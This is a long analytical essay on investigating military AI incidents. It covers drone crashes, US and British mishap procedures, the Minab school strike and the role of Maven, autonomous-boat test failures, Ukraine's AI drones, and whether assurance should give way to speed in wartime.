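Two more drones crashed into the sea off Wales in early 2017, while flying rather than landing. On 13 June 2018 a fifth touched down at West Wales Airport and began to leave the runway. This time the computer made the opposite mistake of not registering the touchdown, so it abandoned the landing and started to climb. The pilot saw the drone heading across the grass and cut its engine, but by then it was airborne again, and it glided into trees beyond the airfield.

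If an engineer sets the computer to require stronger evidence of a touchdown, it will register fewer false ones but miss more real ones. An inquiry therefore has to test a repair for new faults as well as for the old one, although this trade-off doesn't prove that an earlier repair caused the 2018 crash. The crews' part in the accidents also changed. In 2014 they had switched off protections, and in 2018 the pilot intervened without realising that the computer had already changed the plan. An abort button on an attack drone could cause the same confusion.

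### The two American investigations

American forces sort accidents, which they call mishaps, into classes by injury and cost. The Pentagon's main instruction dates from June 2011, and the services' own manuals follow it, among them the U.S. Navy's *Naval Aviation Safety Program* (2024). The Pentagon set the following dollar amounts in October 2019:

| Class | Damage | Or injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
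| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | At least one day off work after the day of the mishap |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | Lesser injuries that the force must record |

Small and medium-sized drones are an exception to the rule about destroyed aircraft, so the class of an accident involving one depends on the cost of the damage. If the imaginary drone cost $50,000 and the tractor $40,000, the accident would be in Class C. This scale suits a broken engine better than faulty software, because all 201 drones share the error that sent one into the tractor, and the next might hit a bus. British guidance comes closer to accounting for this risk, since under it investigators should consider how bad the outcome could have been as well as how bad it was.

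After a serious mishap, American forces usually hold two investigations. In the Air Force, a safety board investigates first, solely to prevent a repeat. It can promise witnesses, including the manufacturer's staff, that the service will keep their statements confidential and will not use them for discipline or in court. A separate accident board then gathers evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary decisions, and to inform families and the public. It receives the wreckage, flight data and other factual material from the safety board, but not the confidential statements, so it has to interview the witnesses again without that promise.

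The courts have upheld this protection. In 1973 Captain Richard Hoover was badly injured when he ejected from an F-106 whose engine had failed. He sued Weber Aircraft, which made the ejection equipment, and the company asked the Air Force for the confidential statements he and a mechanic had given its investigators. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the freedom of information law did not entitle the company to the statements.

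Suppose the soldier supervising the drone had turned down its alarm because it kept going off for no reason. If she expects punishment, she may keep quiet, leaving the engineers unaware that the alarm annoys people. If she trusts the promise, she can tell the safety board, which can recommend a better alarm for every crew. The accident board can still use other evidence, such as the controller's log, to prove what she did.

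Because safety investigators keep some testimony confidential, families and the public cannot see everything the military knows. When an Air Force Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed all eight people on board, the public report attributed the crash to a gearbox failure and the crew's decision to fly on after several warnings. Relatives who read such a report can't check whether a witness confidentially gave the safety board a fuller explanation, such as that crews had learned to treat those warnings as routine.

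The evidence that secrecy makes witnesses more frank is weaker than the long history of the practice suggests. Most of it comes from the armed forces, which also gain from the secrecy. Britain publishes most of its service inquiries and lets panels take evidence on oath, yet still expects witnesses to be frank. Nobody seems to have compared how freely people talk under the two systems.

The American arrangement may still suit the general's purpose well, because the services can share safety findings with units that use the same equipment. A crew may therefore learn more about a failure than a journalist can. The arrangement does less for the public, who have to trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence behind it.

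### Stopping the whole fleet

British reporting and investigation rules do not seem to make a fleet-wide halt automatic. As good practice, the Ministry of Defence advises units to react quickly and consider whether something similar could happen elsewhere, but it does not require this. Commanders and the officials responsible for the equipment then decide what to stop. Senior leaders should hear within an hour of any air accident that leads, or might lead, to an "op pause". JSP 936 is stricter about AI and requires teams to withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably.

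Halting use of a weapon can help trust because crews see that their superiors believed the warning. But in war, losing the weapon may lead to more casualties than the fault would. Suppose a brigade flies an attack drone 100 times a week and would suffer one extra casualty a week without it. If the fault hurts a friendly soldier once in 500 flights, it causes one casualty every five weeks, and grounding the drone would increase casualties. If the fault hurts a soldier once in 50 flights, it causes two casualties a week, and the brigade should stop flying the drone.

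The commander can't tell at first which case he is in. One failure in 300 flights is compatible with a true rate from about one in 12,000 to one in 54. The choice is easy on an exercise, where nobody's life depends on the drone flying tomorrow, but in battle he has to decide before the investigators can tell him much.

In May 2008 the coroner at the inquest into 14 deaths on an RAF Nimrod said that the fleet had never been airworthy and should stop flying. The government refused to ground it, saying the aircraft were safe with the precautions already in place. The RAF had stopped refuelling them in the air after another fuel leak in November 2007, which removed one danger but kept the aircraft available over Afghanistan. This would reassure crews only if they believed the RAF had correctly identified the danger.

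The United States grounded its whole Osprey fleet in December 2023 after a crash. It let the aircraft fly again three months later, but at first told crews to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield. Such a limit may calibrate crews' trust better than simply declaring an aircraft safe, because it shows them where the remaining risk lies. Patriot crews were given no such partial restriction in 2003, when a halt effectively took their system out of the Iraq war.

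A partial halt is harder when the fault is in software. If one batch of batteries catches fire, the Army can withdraw the drones that contain it and keep flying the rest. But every drone with the same image model will make the same mistake in the same conditions, so the Army has to restrict the conditions they fly in, for example by forbidding flights near farms. It could also go back to an older version of the model, if it has kept one without the fault.

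### No separate category for AI

Neither Britain nor the United States appears to have a category, form or database specific to military AI incidents. British units report incidents through general or activity-specific systems. The Ministry of Defence (2023) listed separate Army, Navy and air systems and a Munitions Incident Database, and expected a unified system to replace them. The United States classifies mishaps by injury and cost, regardless of cause.

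British aviation rules come closest to covering the problem without naming AI. The Military Aviation Authority does not normally want a report when a drone (an uncrewed air system, or UAS) in the lower-risk categories is damaged in a planned landing or final manoeuvre. But in its draft, it does ask for one about "any significant deviation from the intended UAS behaviour, response, or Uncrewed Aircraft flight path". A drone that selected a tractor as its target would fit that description, even if every part of it worked as its makers intended. The draft's examples of reportable events also include irregular weapon releases and equipment faults that cause "significant concern to the user", so a crew's loss of confidence can itself be a reason to report.

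Reportable air safety events include those in a flight simulator, if other units could learn from them. This partly answers Lord Hamilton's question about what the ministry would do if a simulated drone killed its simulated operator. Somebody could report it, and investigators could follow it up without waiting for a real casualty.

An AI label on incident reports would make some patterns easier to find. Suppose a drone, a ship's gun and an armoured vehicle all use image models from one supplier, and all three have trouble when the sun is low. If the RAF, Navy and Army each record a single odd event, investigators may not connect them. But the label would help only a little, because people disagree about what counts as AI and the sergeant filling in the report may not know whether the weapon uses it. Fields for the software version, the function that failed and the conditions at the time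 would be more useful to investigators.

The larger gap concerns decision-support systems, which can mislead people without breaking anything. The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026 caused no injury or damage, so it would fit none of the four mishap classes. In Britain it might count as a near miss, but only if someone recognised how close the forces had come to a fight.

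## Can incidents involving AI be investigated well enough to restore confidence?

Good procedures are little help if investigators can't find out what happened. When a weapon uses AI, much of the evidence is data, which survives only if somebody recorded and kept it. A private company may hold some of it, and the rest may be in a town the enemy controls.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose an attack drone dives onto a truck carrying steel pipes and kills the driver, a civilian. An investigator with all the evidence can work out why the drone hit the truck. The drone's video shows the pipes extending over the cab. When she runs the video through the same version of the image model that the drone carried, it labels the truck as a self-propelled gun. A log of the operator's screen shows that he saw this label for six seconds, with no warning that it might be wrong. The manufacturer opens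 its records, and she finds thousands of training pictures of guns but only a dozen of trucks with long loads. At the roadside, her colleagues find the pipes and the driver's delivery papers. She concludes that the model mistook the pipes for a gun barrel because its training included too few trucks like this one, and that the operator had almost no chance to notice the mistake.

Her answer changes if any one of these items is missing:

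| Missing evidence | What she can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| The drone's video | Whether the model mistook the truck for a gun, or picked out a real gun nearby and missed |
| The exact software version | Whether the model was at fault. A newer version may label the truck correctly, which could lead her to blame the operator |
| The log of the operator's screen | Whether the operator ignored a warning or never received one |
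| The manufacturer's cooperation | Why the model made the mistake, and whether the manufacturer already knew of the weakness |
| Access to the site | Whether the truck was civilian at all. The army may record the attack as a success |

The laws of war don't guarantee commanders a thorough investigation. States have to suppress violations, but the law lets them decide how to investigate and what evidence to collect, according to an analysis in Just Security. The Red Cross recommends that states "use all feasible means" to gather and preserve evidence, but an army could argue that fitting a recorder to a cheap drone wasn't feasible.

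### Why a learned model differs from a broken part

When a gearbox fails in flight, engineers can look for a crack, then check the same part in every other aircraft. No part broke in the drone that hit the truck; its image model worked as its training had left it, and every copy has the same weakness. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, such systems are "trained, not programmed", and nobody can reliably predict what they will do in conditions outside their training.

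The investigator therefore has to experiment. She might edit the pipes out of the video and find that the model's score for "gun" drops from 0.93 to 0.20, while removing the truck's shadow lowers it only to 0.90. That would be good evidence that the pipes caused the mistake, but she still wouldn't know whether ladders or a crane would cause it too. The military ethicist Joseph Chapa told a hearing in Washington that relatively small changes in the input can produce very different results from statistical AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The army therefore can't assume that adding pictures of pipes to the training data will be enough to fix the fault.

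With the video and the right software, the investigator can repeat the model's mistake as often as she likes, which makes her job easier in one respect than examining wreckage. Chatbots are harder to test this way because they may answer the same question differently each time. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises officers on targets. The officers are under pressure and word their questions urgently, and the chatbot starts to prioritize speed over accuracy. An investigator who had only the chatbot's answers would miss that the wording of the questions caused the problem.

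An army may be able to show that a repair works without fully explaining the mistake. If the old model mistook one truck in 500 for a gun, and the new one identifies about 1,500 different, realistic trucks without an error, the army can be 95% confident that the error rate has fallen.

Deciding who was responsible is harder. An investigator has to establish what people knew, or had reason to know, before the attack. Just Security's analysis points out that with an autonomous weapon, programmers and engineers may have made some of the important decisions long before. In the truck case, the manufacturer collected too few pictures, an official accepted the safety case, and a commander sent the drone to a road that trucks used. Each of them contributed to the death, but perhaps none of them broke the law.

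### The strike on the school in Minab

The most important current test of such an inquiry involves a decision-support system. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reported that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Earlier reports, such as The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026), put the death toll at 175 or more.

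The school grounds had belonged to the neighbouring naval base until 2015. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website, and online maps labelled it as a school. Yet the American target database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One intelligence analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

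Before the war, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that this left too little time to finalise the targets. They blamed an accumulation of smaller decisions, including cuts to the staff who protect civilians and too much reliance on AI.

The Pentagon has published none of these findings. Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that within days of the strike American investigators thought U.S. forces were probably responsible. Later in March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the strike. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according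 to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). CNN later reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

By September, officials were saying that the investigation into the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon responded that the investigation was still under way. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report.

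### What part AI played

The AI in question is in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan operations. The Tomahawks did not choose their own targets. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the US military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war, but the military has not confirmed what part they played in this strike.

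Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that staff had fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. They said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes, and that some staff at Central Command had expected it to flag outdated information. Bloomberg could not establish why staff expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

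If this account is right, humans made the original mistake, and AI may have made it harder to catch. Relying on software for a check it was not performing is a form of over-trust. But such intelligence errors also happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers picked the wrong building and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there.

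Some politicians have gone further than the evidence. Two senior House Democrats wrote that the public had a right to know "if" the forces had killed schoolchildren on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot", according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Nobody has shown publicly that a chatbot recommended the school. Three senators cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated data, but the material they released did not independently establish this, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

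Investigators would need to know what Maven showed about the site to learn how much it mattered. If it displayed the date of the intelligence and officers ignored it, better training might help. If it hid the date, the display was part of the cause. They would also need a copy of Maven as it was in February, because Palantir has since changed it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven now re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has already caught some anomalies. This may be an improvement, but it also gives staff more reason to leave the checking to Maven. Staff can't tell how much checking they should still do themselves without a published miss rate.

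### The hearing of 16 September

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists academics and campaigners as witnesses but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a poor place to establish what had happened at Minab. The witnesses mostly discussed whether a person who approves a target really controls the decision.

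Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the software. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI speeds up targeting, it becomes hard to tell afterwards whether anybody exercised real judgement.

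Good records could partly solve Klasing's problem. If a log shows that an officer approved 60 targets in ten minutes, he spent an average of ten seconds on each. An investigator can't know what he was thinking, but can conclude that he had no time to study the satellite pictures. Chapa wanted policymakers to ask whether each military AI system's decisions can be audited afterwards, and warned that auditing gets harder as systems become more complex. He also called for specialised training for people who work on targeting.

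### The staff who were meant to prevent civilian harm

In August 2021 American forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. The Biden administration then built up teams to prevent and respond to civilian harm, and in 2022 Congress created a Pentagon office for the same work. The teams mapped where civilians lived and worked, estimated how many might be near a target, and suggested less dangerous ways to attack it.

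Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut their staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and commanders had also decided to leave the team out of the planning.

One person could hardly have reviewed all the targets. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work, while ten people could finish in under a week. It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school. But the school was visible from space, and a reviewer asked to map the civilians around the base might well have looked at a current picture.

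Amnesty International USA accuses the Pentagon of weakening these safeguards and breaking American law. It points to the 2025 air campaign in Yemen, which reportedly caused hundreds of civilian casualties, so the problem is wider than AI. Central Command says it is improving its protection of civilians. In October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some allies, although this can't replace the work of nine people who check targets.

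The cuts also weaken the follow-up to a strike, because the forces need people to examine reports of civilian deaths and pass on the lessons. A force may trust its software more if it doesn't hear about its mistakes.

### Forces that investigate themselves

Critics object that armed forces judge their own conduct, keep the evidence secret and seldom hold anyone responsible. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. Just Security's analysis notes that states have often faced criticism for calling a harmful strike an accident when it had systemic causes. AI could make it easier to call a strike an accident, since nobody may have foreseen the software's mistake.

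The Pentagon's delay in releasing its own report adds to the suspicion. On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In its non-binding report, the mission concluded that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Outsiders can't compare the two accounts until the Pentagon releases its report.

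Soldiers and their families can lose confidence too. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Army investigators concluded that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent loss of life, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Army briefed the families but has not published the heavily redacted report, which runs to almost 400 pages. Several relatives complained of a lack of accountability, and an officer who survived the attack called for an independent investigation. AI was not at issue, but the case suggests a problem with the general's argument, because an inquiry that people consider self-serving may fail to restore trust even among the force's own members.

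The forces have serious reasons to investigate themselves. They hold the secret records and employ people who understand them. A full account of Minab might reveal how American intelligence watches Iranian bases, or how an enemy could feed Maven false data. Witnesses may also speak more frankly in private. In March, even the UN human rights office called on whichever force had carried out the attack to investigate it.

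Protecting sources can justify redacting parts of a report, but not withholding all of it until after an election. The argument that witnesses need confidentiality to speak frankly is also weaker here, because the American promise of confidentiality applies to safety investigations, and Hegseth called this one a command investigation. American forces have done better before. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. About seven months later, the Pentagon published a redacted report and said it had disciplined 16 people, though critics objected that none of them faced criminal charges.

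An investigator can be independent of the chain of command and still have access to secrets. The three senators asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to give their inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to the Minab case and to the false AI report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. An inspector general could examine Maven's logs and publish conclusions without releasing the logs.

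Congress may also force the Pentagon to share the final Minab report. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send it to a committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar aims. But under the House wording, the 30 days never start if the Pentagon keeps calling the investigation unfinished. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) write in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will control both chambers and have subpoena power from 3 January 2027. A subpoena might get the report to legislators without making it public.

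### Repeated assessment, recorders and shared reports

Kwik assumes that some first failures are unavoidable, even if a force has tested carefully and acted in good faith. He argues that the force should then do everything feasible to prevent a second. In one of his examples, autonomous drones kill several civilians in a month because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from a particular angle, causes errors in the image model. Several platoons have similar incidents. A commander who knows only of his own platoon's case will probably call it an accident, but an officer who receives every platoon's report can see the pattern and restrict the drones.

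Under this scheme, which Kwik calls iterative assessment, reviewers reconsider a weapon as evidence arrives from the field, and commanders use the same evidence when they plan attacks. He does not claim that the law already requires all of it. He admits that much of it exists in military doctrine and that the difficulty is doing it consistently. Minab shows how it can fail. An analyst had noticed that the site had changed years before the strike, but the information never reached the people choosing targets. Iterative assessment needs connected databases and enough staff to read the reports, and the Pentagon has just cut some of those staff.

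A compulsory event recorder would help investigators gather evidence. At four megabits a second, video of a 40-minute drone flight takes up 1.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. But the card may burn in the explosion or fall into enemy hands. The drone could instead transmit its last ten seconds of video, about five megabytes, though jamming might block the signal.

Recording is much easier for software in a headquarters. A system like Maven could store what each officer saw, the age of the intelligence, the software version and the time of each approval. The US National Archives already advises agencies to keep records of how they use AI and what it produces if they rely on it for decisions. Someone outside the unit should hold the copies, so that nobody involved in a bad strike can delete them. Recording can reduce trust, because officers may resent a machine that times their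 decisions, but it can also clear an officer whose screen showed the wrong information.

Allies that buy the same software could also share reports of its failures. If one army discovers that a drone mistakes pipes on a truck for gun barrels, its allies would want to know before their own drones make the same mistake. But an enemy who obtained the report could fix pipes to trucks to draw fire onto them. A closed system among users of the same product is therefore more realistic than a public register. Reports could leave out the place and the unit but still give the software version, the conditions and the mistake.

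### What states have accepted

Governments have discussed responsible military AI at summits in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but none of the summits produced a system for reporting incidents. The documents they endorsed are not binding. The Seoul document says people should be able to understand and trace what military AI produces, which would help investigators. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present supported a declaration encouraging states to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allows. The United States and China did not sign it.

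Countries are discussing binding rules on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already covers mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). On 21 November, the convention's 128 member states gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status.

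The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any one state can block a decision. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Banning unpredictable weapons would prevent some of the incidents that are hardest to investigate.

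The decision in Geneva does not appear to commit any state to report or investigate AI incidents. The experts could still add such a duty before 2028, but it might apply only to autonomous weapons. A duty that narrow would probably not cover the strike on Minab, because people approved and launched it.

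## Should assurance give way to speed in wartime?

A weapon protects nobody while it is in trials or while investigators examine why it failed. Lord Houghton of Richmond, who led the British armed forces from 2013 to 2016, raised this problem at the hearing where Copinger-Symes linked trust to investigation. He told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that AI weapons must be most beneficial when a force uses them at the greatest technical risk. Opponents, many of them non-state groups, will not hesitate to take that risk. He feared that Britain would be too scared of the technology to exploit it, and asked whether the committee should recommend "some sort of slack" in the rules.

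Houghton also mentioned witnesses who thought some of what AI will do is impossible to simulate. If they are right, some evidence about a weapon can come only from using it, and a force that insists on complete evidence beforehand will never field it.

Cartlidge agreed that Britain must not naively hold itself back, but said it had to stay within international law. Lincoln read out the ministry's principle that its AI must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Copinger-Symes, who was closer to Houghton, said the law of war "does not ask us to lose". He treated investigating failures as part of moving quickly, saying that forces on operations learn by failing fast, debriefing after every mission and trying again. He wanted procurement at home to work at that speed.

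The ministry already buys some equipment before it is perfect. Cartlidge described aiming for about 70% of the ideal, then improving the equipment in service. But he was talking about capability, and a drone with 70% of the desired range is much easier to accept than one that picks the right target 70% of the time.

### The American strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth argued bluntly for speed in the Pentagon's AI strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system does what its makers and users intend.

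Hegseth wanted the forces to have the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials were to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

A critic writing for Inkstick objected that Hegseth's strategy measures success by how fast the forces adopt technology, not by reliability or performance. That is only partly fair, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact" and wanted operators' feedback within days. But the leaders of his main projects must report every month on how fast they deploy, and the strategy does not require them to count incidents, so a leader who quickly fielded a faulty system could look successful for some time.

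The 30-day target is mainly about general-purpose models, many of which will do office work. Meeting it would be very hard for a weapon. The trial flights needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 could take the whole month, and by then a newer model may be due.

Hegseth had already reduced independent testing. In May 2025 he ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee realistic weapons tests independently of the services. He limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, roughly half its previous size, and said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require. The 2026 strategy then put pressure on the remaining testing. The new board cannot waive tests that the law requires, but a smaller office has fewer people to notice unrealistic tests.

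### Fielding early in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 18 August 2026 that the country's forces were using more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision to strike Russian targets, according to LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026). The Kyiv Independent had reported the same figure by May, so it gives little indication of whether use grew over the summer. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such technology.

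The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes software that finds a drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored maps if the enemy jams satellite navigation. A neural network picks out equipment and people in the video. Once the drone has locked onto a target, it can keep flying towards it even if jamming cuts the operator's radio link. The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on every target. A drone used this way is AI-enabled but not an autonomous weapon.

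Combat results then go back to the manufacturers. The ministry's Avengers Labs lets companies train models on five million labelled battlefield frames, most from the forces' own combat software, and the ministry keeps adding more. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, argued that the side with the faster innovation cycle wins a technological war, UNN reported.

Ukraine loses a lot by delaying AI-enabled drones for longer trials. Drones with AI navigation can often destroy a target with one or two aircraft instead of eight or nine, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Suppose a brigade has 90 drones a week. At nine drones per target it hits 10 targets, and at two per target it hits 45. If it waits ten weeks for a longer trial, it hits 350 fewer targets, and some of the targets it didn't hit will kill its soldiers.

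Ukraine does test, but briefly. In one trial, drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with no help from the pilot. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed and received recommendations for purchase, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* records. If a drone's true chance of a hit is p, and one attempt does not affect the next, its chance of passing is

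3p² − 2p³

A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing the test, and one that hits 30% of the time still has about a 22% chance. The test may be good enough for Ukraine's purpose, because a drone that needs two attempts per target is more than four times as efficient as one that needs nine, and troops can stop using a bad model, as they did with Anduril's Altius. It is much less useful for judging the danger to civilians, because the scenario had a single target and the ministry mentions no civilian vehicles or decoys.

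About two years ago, ten Ukrainian drones flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to any operator, according to a drone engineer quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People who later flew other drones over the area found that the attack had hit about two soldiers and a truck. The engineer's account is the only public evidence for this, and the ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation. If he is right, nobody watched the attack, so nobody could have learned what else the drones had nearly hit.

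### The drone boats of 2025

American tests in 2025 showed the risks of hurrying. In July the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one of them stalled. As officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. Reuters revealed the collision that August, citing videos and a dozen people familiar with the programme.

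Saronic and BlackSea, the rival companies that built the boats in the collision, declined to comment, as did the Navy. The Pentagon called its tests part of a "competitive and iterative approach". Two of Reuters' sources said the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris would not discuss the contract but said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

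In another exercise, in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software failed to follow instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Personnel spent the night towing boats to shore. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors warned of continuous safety violations and complained that Anduril had misguided the military. They wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected and checked the software immediately. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the passage.

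The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, Anduril replied in a blog post that "we do fail … a lot". A columnist at Semafor thought Anduril was doing very well if failed tests were the worst criticism of it.

He has a point. Engineers run tests to find faults, and these tests found them without seriously hurting anyone, so the failures are weak evidence that the Navy was moving too fast. But the sailors were warning about what would happen if work continued with the same software. A hurried programme depends more on such warnings because it has fewer other chances to catch a fault.

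A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the collision and the capsizing involved human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Each supplier could have tested its part thoroughly and still missed the communication failure. Shutting down can also be dangerous. In July a stalled boat was an obstacle, and in a battle it would be an easy target.

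### Quality as a form of safety

Some experts reject the choice between speed and safety. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, argued in 2026 that "high quality is the only true form of safety". In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, the former official calls safety versus performance a false dichotomy, because an accurate and reliable model protects both the soldier and the people around the target.

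This argument is persuasive for mistakes that harm both military effectiveness and civilians. If an image model stops confusing buses with troop carriers, the army wastes fewer drones and kills fewer civilians. But measuring quality takes time, which Houghton and Hegseth want to save. The former official wants rigorous statistical testing before any model reaches combat, so he or she firmly favors assurance over speed.

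In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic made the narrower claim that current AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that suppliers should accept any lawful use, a condition that Hegseth's strategy had already required officials to write into contracts. That condition settles who decides how the models are used, but does not address whether they are reliable enough.

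Anthropic knows how often its models make mistakes in general, but not how the Pentagon would build one into a weapon or what checks it would add. The Pentagon, though it knows its weapons, depends on Anthropic for much of what it knows about the model. Test results for a particular weapon would be more useful than either party's assurance. The former intelligence official seems to support Anthropic on this point, writing that nobody should expect a general model to perform perfectly at autonomous targeting if it wasn't trained for it.

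### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides want weapons that work, and much of their disagreement is about numbers that neither has. Suppose an army is deciding whether to test a new drone for another six weeks. The drone would save two of its soldiers a week, so waiting costs 12 lives. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the drone has a serious fault which the extra tests would find, and that this fault would kill someone once in 50 flights. If n is the number of flights before anyone notices the fault in combat, the expected number of deaths from fielding the drone now is

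0.3 × n / 50

If the army notices the problem after 200 flights, the expected toll is 1.2 deaths, and it should field the drone immediately. If noticing takes 5,000 flights, the expected toll is 30 deaths, and it should wait. At 2,000 flights, fielding the drone immediately and waiting would each lead to 12 expected deaths.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters who gets hurt. A unit knows at once when a drone kills its own operator, but if the drone kills a farmer in a village that the enemy holds, the army may count the flight as a success and never notice the fault. Combat feedback is therefore better at revealing faults that harm the army's own people or let the target escape than faults that harm civilians.

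Combat provides evidence that a trial can't, because a real enemy changes his jamming and camouflage in ways that testers may not have imagined. But the evidence has gaps. The ministry says Avengers Labs detects 70% of the enemy equipment in the forces' video streams. It doesn't say how often the software marks a civilian vehicle as an enemy one, and a commander would need that figure before letting such software choose targets.

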